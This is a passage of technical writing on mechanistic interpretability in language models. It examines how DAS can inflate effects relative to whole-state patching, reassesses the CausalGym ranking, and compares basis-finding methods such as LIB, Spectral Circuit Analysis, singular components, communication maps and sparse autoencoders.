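Patching the learned direction at "cherished" increases the attention from later words to that position, and holding that attention fixed removes nearly all of the excess. The excess remains at the readout because no attention comes after it.

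At 4,300 locations, DAS had a significant positive effect where whole-state patching had none. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 and 90% below 0.43, but a researcher who looked only at the DAS effects could still conclude that the network uses these locations for the task. Holding attention fixed removed about three quarters of the summed DAS effect at these locations, but only a tenth of the summed whole-state effect across the map.

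Changing the loss helped here only when the new loss targeted the location's own whole-state effect. The learned effect then came close to that target. With a squared error that targeted the total effect, the learned effect was still inflated at most locations, because a single location usually carries only part of the total effect.

An untrained direction can also inflate the effect. Outside the indirect object task, the difference between the mean activations of the two kinds of input gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect, and the mean gradient gave 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. Training with cross-entropy favours directions of this kind.

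### The CausalGym ranking

These results change how to interpret the published ranking from CausalGym, a benchmark that uses 29 grammatical tasks to compare methods for finding directions. DAS ranks first, with scores typically two to three times those of whole-state patching at every model size.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 entries, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After they corrected the swap, simple methods such as the difference of means rose to about the level of whole-state patching on the 19 affected tasks. DAS still scored above whole-state patching on all 19 at each of the five model sizes they re-ran.

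CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. DAS was typically more selective than whole-state patching only in the two smallest of the nine models. DAS therefore ranks first mostly because it is trained to produce large effects. Some of the benchmark's conclusions still hold, though. In Pythia-1b, the route that CausalGym inferred for words such as "ever", which need an earlier "no", matches the locations where whole-state patching has the largest effects.

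Another study reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% at a site where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. That interval includes 100%, so this excess may be noise.

### Limits of the whole-state reference

The study used only base models, not models trained to follow instructions. The subspaces it tested inside the network were one-dimensional, and almost all of those tests used models with at most a billion parameters. The reference can also miss effects that require three or more parts of a sentence to change together, or that pass through the earlier tokens of a phrase.

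Whole-state patching copies everything that differs between the two inputs, so it is a fair reference only if the hypothesis predicts the source input's own answer. The hypothesis did so in the study's tasks, but not in the AND network from the previous section, where the rotated coordinate rightly did better than the whole vector. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing input pairs that differ only in the variable of interest.

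The reference also measures a net effect, so it can be near zero when two real signals cancel. An effect of the right size can also come from the wrong direction, as with (1, 1, 0) in the tiny network. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't claim to settle whether such directions are illusions. Their comparison shows only how much of an effect the network itself produces at that location.

### Checks on a learned effect

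The most useful check is to report the effect of patching the whole state beside the effect of patching the learned subspace, which takes only a few extra runs per pair. Both effects need intervals from the same test pairs. If the learned effect is larger, the excess shouldn't count as further evidence that the network uses the location. If the whole-state effect is near zero, the learned effect isn't evidence that the network ordinarily uses the location unless another experiment reveals a cancellation. Effect sizes are better than accuracy for this comparison, because two patches that both get every answer right can still differ greatly in effect.

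Retraining with a squared-error loss whose target is the whole-state effect shows how much the result depends on the loss. If the two losses give similar directions as well as similar effects, the original direction is more credible. The difference of means is a useful third direction to compare because it needs no training.

The final test should use pairs with new names and new templates. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS can overfit when the training data contains few names. But new pairs won't remove inflation that comes from the loss. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 224 combinations where a single direction could exceed the total effect, and cross-entropy DAS was still inflated in 223 of them on new prompts about cities.

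Random directions are a weak control by themselves because almost any trained direction will have a larger effect. To first order, a random direction's average effect is the whole-state effect divided by the number of dimensions, or about 0.13% of the whole-state effect in a stream with 768 dimensions. A harder control is to train a direction of the same size on arbitrary labels, as CausalGym does.

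A random-model control repeats the whole procedure, including training the subspace, on a network with random weights. A high score there means the method can produce the effect without anything the network learned, as the flexible maps did in the untrained Pythia models. Replacing only one component's weights with random ones, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, tests whether that component's training matters.

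For a single edge, the reference for a learned direction's effect is the edge's exact score, which measures the effect of replacing the whole vector on that connection. Suppose edge A has an exact score of 0.30 and edge B has 0.05, while learned directions on the two edges have effects of 0.36 and 0.40. Ranking by learned effect would put B first, even though 0.35 of its 0.40 is in excess of its exact score. The learned direction on B may still be worth studying, but it isn't a reason to rank B higher without other evidence that the network uses it.

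## Do bases found without a hypothesis give clearer edges?

DAS needs a hypothesis, and training a subspace to fit it can produce an effect that the network itself doesn't have. Other methods find directions without a hypothesized variable. Some compute them from the network's activations, gradients or weights, and others train a second network to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions. Researchers call a direction a feature when they treat it as one unit.

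If a basis matched the network's computation, each feature should interact with only a few others, so the graph would need fewer edges. An edge in such a graph usually joins two single features, so its score depends on the basis, unlike the score of a whole edge.

### Principal components and the Local Interaction Basis

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and computing them requires only the activations. They can be misleading because activations may vary strongly along a direction that no later layer uses.

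*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to find and remove directions that the network ignores. The theory comes from *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which points out that many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, weights that write to an ignored direction can change without affecting the output. A basis that leaves out these directions should show the computation more clearly.

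The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate channels:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Channel $i$ has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a singular value $s_i$, which measures how strongly it passes a signal on. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. LIB starts at the last layer and works backwards, with these steps at each earlier layer:

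1. Find the principal components, drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest so that all vary equally.
2. For every input in the dataset, compute the gradient of each feature in the next layer with respect to each remaining direction, and stack these gradients into one matrix.
3. Use the input directions of that matrix as the new axes. Drop those with singular values near zero, and scale the others by their singular values.

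In a made-up layer, two coordinates $a$ and $b$ vary independently and by the same amount, and the next layer computes $y_1 = 2(a+b)$ and $y_2 = a-b$. Both coordinates affect both outputs, so there are four edges. Principal components can't simplify this, because the activations vary equally in every direction. The gradient matrix has input directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). With coordinates along these directions, $p = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, the outputs become $y_1 = 2\sqrt{2}\,p$ and $y_2 = \sqrt{2}\,q$, so only two edges remain.

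For one input, this choice always gives the sparsest interactions, but Bushnaq and colleagues haven't proved this for a whole dataset. Because of the rescaling, LIB is not a rotation.

To score an edge from feature $j$ to feature $i$ in the next layer, they use integrated gradients:

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial f_j}\big(\alpha f(x)\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad E_{ij} = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_x A_{ij}(x)^2}$$

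Here $f(x)$ contains the layer's features on input $x$, and $F$ computes the next layer's features from them. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling across inputs. The score measures influence on the next layer instead of on an output metric, and it needs no counterfactual input. It therefore covers whatever the network does on the dataset rather than one specific behaviour.

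### How many edges does LIB save?

Bushnaq and colleagues remove an edge by setting feature $j$ to zero only in the calculation of feature $i$. They remove the lowest-scoring edges first and count how many they have to keep.

LIB was tested on five small transformers trained from different random starts to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer edges than a basis of principal components did in the attention layer of all five models, but in the MLP layer of only three.

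LIB's features were not clearly easier to interpret than principal components. Models trained on this task tend to represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a clean feature should follow a single frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues checked the ten most important features in each of three layers. Across the five models, 74 LIB features had over 90% of their variation at one frequency, compared with 68 principal components. LIB's lead comes entirely from one model, and without it the counts are 61 for LIB and 63 for principal components.

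LIB did better on a small image classifier, where it needed fewer edges in every layer of all five trained copies. It also found one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Setting the value along LIB's direction to the average for the correct group, animals or vehicles, raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the direction represents this distinction.

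The advantage nearly disappeared in GPT-2 small. With either basis, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the edges before the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1. They could remove slightly more with LIB in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. Two layers of 768 features have about 590,000 edges between them, so keeping only 5% still leaves nearly 30,000. The researchers could make little sense of the features or their connections, apart from a few features that track position in the text.

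LIB was consistently sparser in the attention and MLP layers of TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model. Bushnaq and colleagues say even a similar gain in GPT-2 small wouldn't be enough for a detailed analysis. They suspect that language models use more features than a layer has dimensions. If so, no basis with one axis per dimension could separate them all.

### Gradients that paraphrases share

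Spectral Circuit Analysis, the method in *Beyond Patching*, looks for directions in the model's weight space. It starts from the gradient of the task loss with respect to each weight. Paraphrases of a prompt differ in wording but need the same computation, so directions that their gradients share should reflect that computation.

The study uses 100 prompts per task with five paraphrases each, and averages the gradients over the five. For each layer, it stacks the 100 averages for the attention heads into one matrix and those for the MLP into another. A singular value decomposition of each matrix then finds the directions that account for 95% of the total squared singular values. The score of a unit $u$ in block $B$ (the heads or the MLP of one layer) is

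$$I(u) = c_B \cdot \frac{\|U_u\|_F^2}{n_u}$$

where $U_u$ is the part of the kept directions that falls on the unit's own weights, $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries, and $n_u$ is the number of weights. The factor $c_B$ measures agreement between prompts. It is 1 if all 100 gradients point the same way and near 0 if they cancel. Every kept direction counts equally, however large its singular value.

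A unit is either a head, represented by its value and output matrices, or one of the two matrices of an MLP. GPT-2 small has 168 units, and none is an edge. The method can therefore suggest that two heads matter for a task, but it can't indicate whether one sends its output to the other.

The scores need no counterfactual inputs, although the loss typically compares a right answer with a wrong one. The evaluation, however, replaces the top-ranked heads' activations with counterfactual ones and measures how quickly the behaviour fades. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the ranking was about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and on four of them it did better than both within the first ten heads. Two controls, one using only the size of the same gradients and the other only their agreement in direction, did worse, so the decomposition seems to help. The test left out the MLPs.

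How similar the gradients are for paraphrases of the same prompt depends on the task. On one version of subject-verb agreement, the distance between the gradients for two paraphrases was 13% of the distance between the average gradients for two different prompts. The figure was 57% for indirect objects and 81% for a task about coloured objects, where the assumption of a shared direction looks much weaker.

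The study also uses these directions to look for heads that serve only one family of tasks. Restricting the residual stream to directions from two heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the logit difference by 0.32 and 0.40 on two number-comparison tasks. The table also marks significant falls on four of the other ten tasks, including one of 0.50 on indirect objects, although the text describes the effects on all ten as negligible. The two heads may therefore be less specialised than the study claims.

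### Singular components of attention heads

Weights also define directions, and these are the same for every prompt. Each head has one combined matrix that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues measure how well a later head's matrix $R$ reads what an earlier head's matrix $W$ writes with a composition score:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

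In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found this score too noisy to be useful on whole heads in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads known to communicate in the indirect object circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split each head's matrix into its singular components (up to 64) and scored each one separately.

A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose the writer has 64 equally strong output directions and the reader has 64 equally strong input directions in a 768-dimensional stream. One pair of directions matches exactly, and the rest are oriented at random. The whole-head score is about 0.039, barely above the 0.036 expected by chance. The matching component alone scores 0.125, more than three times the chance level.

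The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small resemble this case. One component of head 6 in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average when paired with a name mover head. Merullo and colleagues deleted such components from the weights and measured the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. Deleting the best-connected component of a single S-inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, though it had little effect for one of the four heads.

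Keeping only the best-connected component in each S-inhibition head left a difference of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the full model. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value left a difference of 0.04. The size of a component's singular value is therefore a poor guide to its role in the task.

Merullo and colleagues also recovered much of the known circuit from the weights alone. But they started from a component they already knew to be important and judged by eye which heads stood out. The method also failed on one kind of connection, where no single component stood out. Through this connection, head 11 in layer 4 passes information about the previous token to the keys of an induction head, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

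### Masks over singular directions

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) learn which singular directions a task needs. They decompose the matrices of every head and MLP in GPT-2 small and train a mask over the resulting directions, much as Edge Pruning trains a mask over edges. For most matrices, a masked direction receives its counterfactual activation.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence from full model | Exact match |
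|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Comparing years | 4.8% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Gendered pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues call the impact of this pruning minimal, which is hard to reconcile with an exact match of 0.33. The year task may be a harsh test, because many later years are acceptable answers with similar probabilities.

The masks show which directions inside a component matter, but not which component uses them, so they give no edge scores. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that analysing each matrix separately can miss interactions between components, and that a high mask value doesn't establish a direction's causal role.

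### A map of all potential connections

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applies the composition score to every possible writer and reader, including single MLP neurons and the embeddings. If the writer and reader have random orientations in a stream of $d$ dimensions, the squared score averages exactly $1/d$, so all kinds of pairs have the same chance level. Wang also discusses an earlier 2026 ranking of head pairs that compared subspaces without weighting directions by their singular values.

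In GPT-2 small, 47% of the scores between heads are significantly above chance, so a significant score isn't enough to identify an edge. Wang therefore compares each pair of heads with other pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers, and keeps the outliers. This selects 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections.

The map ranks head 11 in layer 4 as the strongest writer to the keys of all five induction heads. Merullo and colleagues couldn't find this head's connection in single components, probably because information about which token came before needs many dimensions, whereas the choice between two names needs only one. Splitting a head into components helps when the signal takes up few dimensions, but may hide a signal spread across many.

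Wang then divided the graph into groups of closely connected heads. In each of ten runs of the grouping algorithm, one group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. Fixing the 30 heads' activations at their means removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads matched by layer. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the map helped identify other heads that matter for copying. But this tests nodes, and cutting the selected edges while leaving the heads in place would test the map more directly.

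A second test deletes two directions from the residual stream at every layer. To choose them, Wang pools the read and write matrices of all heads with the embeddings, finds the ten directions they share most strongly, and takes the two that carry the most position information relative to token information. In models with no position matrix, the method doesn't rely on weights alone, because Wang estimates the position information from activations.

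| Model | Copying lost, Wang's directions | Copying lost, top two principal components | Rise in text loss, Wang's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 87.4% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 88.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 86.6% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 42.0% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 78.0% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 84.5% | 8.6 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of copying in these models. Wang left out GPT-Neo-125M, where deleting random directions removed 60 to 98%.

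The last column weakens the claim that these directions are specific to copying. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, so the Pythia models could hardly predict ordinary text after the deletion. The GPT-2 results are more convincing, because deleting principal components raised the text loss by 3.4 to 7.7. The components still removed more copying than Wang's directions in two of the three GPT-2 models.

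Wang also stresses that the map shows potential connections. Two heads can have well-matched weights and still pass no information between them on a given prompt, whereas an edge score from patching measures what happens on particular inputs.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder drops the limit of one feature per dimension. It learns a dictionary of directions, often many times more than the layer has dimensions, and describes each activation with the few that are active:

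$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $v_i$ is a dictionary direction, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Researchers call such a dictionary an overcomplete basis. Its directions can't all be perpendicular, and the same vector can have several descriptions. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for example, the vector (1, 1) can be written as the sum of the first two or as the third alone. Training favours the second description because it uses fewer directions.

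Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build circuits from these features. They score each feature with attribution patching or integrated gradients, keep those above a threshold, and then score the edges between them. To first order, and with the sign convention used so far, the edge from feature $u$ to a later feature $w$ scores

$$s(u \to w) = \frac{\partial M}{\partial w}\;\frac{\partial w}{\partial u}\;(u_{\text{clean}} - u_{\text{counterfactual}})$$

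If $u$ differs by 2 between the inputs, $w$ changes by 0.5 per unit of $u$, and the metric changes by 0.6 per unit of $w$, the edge scores $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. This score counts only the effect that passes through one feature of the receiving node, while EAP's gradient covers everything the node does with its input.

The error terms need scores too. For an ordinary edge whose activation difference is $d$ and whose gradient is $g$,

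$$d^{\top}g = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, v_i^{\top} g + \Delta\varepsilon^{\top} g$$

where $\Delta$ means the clean value minus the counterfactual one. The features alone don't add up to the edge's EAP score unless the error happens to contribute nothing. Suppose $d$ is (4, 3), $g$ is (1, 2), and the dictionary reproduces only (4, 1) of the difference. The missing part, (0, 2), has 16% of the squared length of $d$ but contributes 4 of the total score of 10. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations well can therefore still miss much of what matters for a task.

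Marks and colleagues kept the reconstruction errors as extra nodes in the graph and found that circuits of features needed far fewer nodes than circuits of neurons for comparable faithfulness. But an error node is a whole vector that nobody has interpreted, so counting it as one node understates the complexity of the feature circuits. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely reduced faithfulness.

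The neuron circuits described earlier give some reason to doubt that neurons need replacing. Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit was small, and Li and Subramani's circuits were task-specific, but these results don't show that neuron circuits beat feature circuits on the same model and task. In the MIB benchmark, autoencoder features were also worse than standard dimensions for locating hypothesised variables.

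Autoencoders do have an advantage in readability. Bushnaq and colleagues judged autoencoder features easier to understand than those from the rival method they were testing.

### The methods on the same criteria

| Method | Fewer edges at equal performance? | Causal test | Stability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | Yes in small networks, barely in GPT-2 small | Removing edges | Gains vary between training runs | About 24 GPU-hours for GPT-2 small |
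| Spectral Circuit Analysis | Doesn't score edges | Patching top heads | Averages over paraphrases, which agree less on some tasks | 500 gradient runs per task |
| Singular components | No count at equal faithfulness | Deleting components | Fixed by the weights | One decomposition per matrix |
| Masked singular directions | Counts directions only | Masking many directions together | Exact match varies by 0.06 to 0.07 | Mask training for each task |
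| Communication map | No count at equal faithfulness | Fixing heads, deleting directions | Scores fixed by the weights, induction group stable in ten runs | 15 seconds for GPT-2 small |
| Autoencoder features | Fewer nodes than neurons if error nodes stay | Removing features | Depends on the trained dictionary | One autoencoder per location |

Stability means different things in these rows. Scores computed from weights don't depend on the prompts, so they can't show which connections a particular task uses. An autoencoder's features are fixed once it is trained, but retraining from a different random start may produce different features.

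Edge counts from different bases also aren't directly comparable. If a researcher splits two nodes into 100 features each, the single edge between them becomes 10,000 edges, and keeping only 1% of these still leaves 100 to explain. LIB and principal components start from similar numbers of features, so comparing their edge counts is fair. A comparison between neurons and an autoencoder should report the absolute number of edges, count the error nodes separately, and test both circuits at the same faithfulness.
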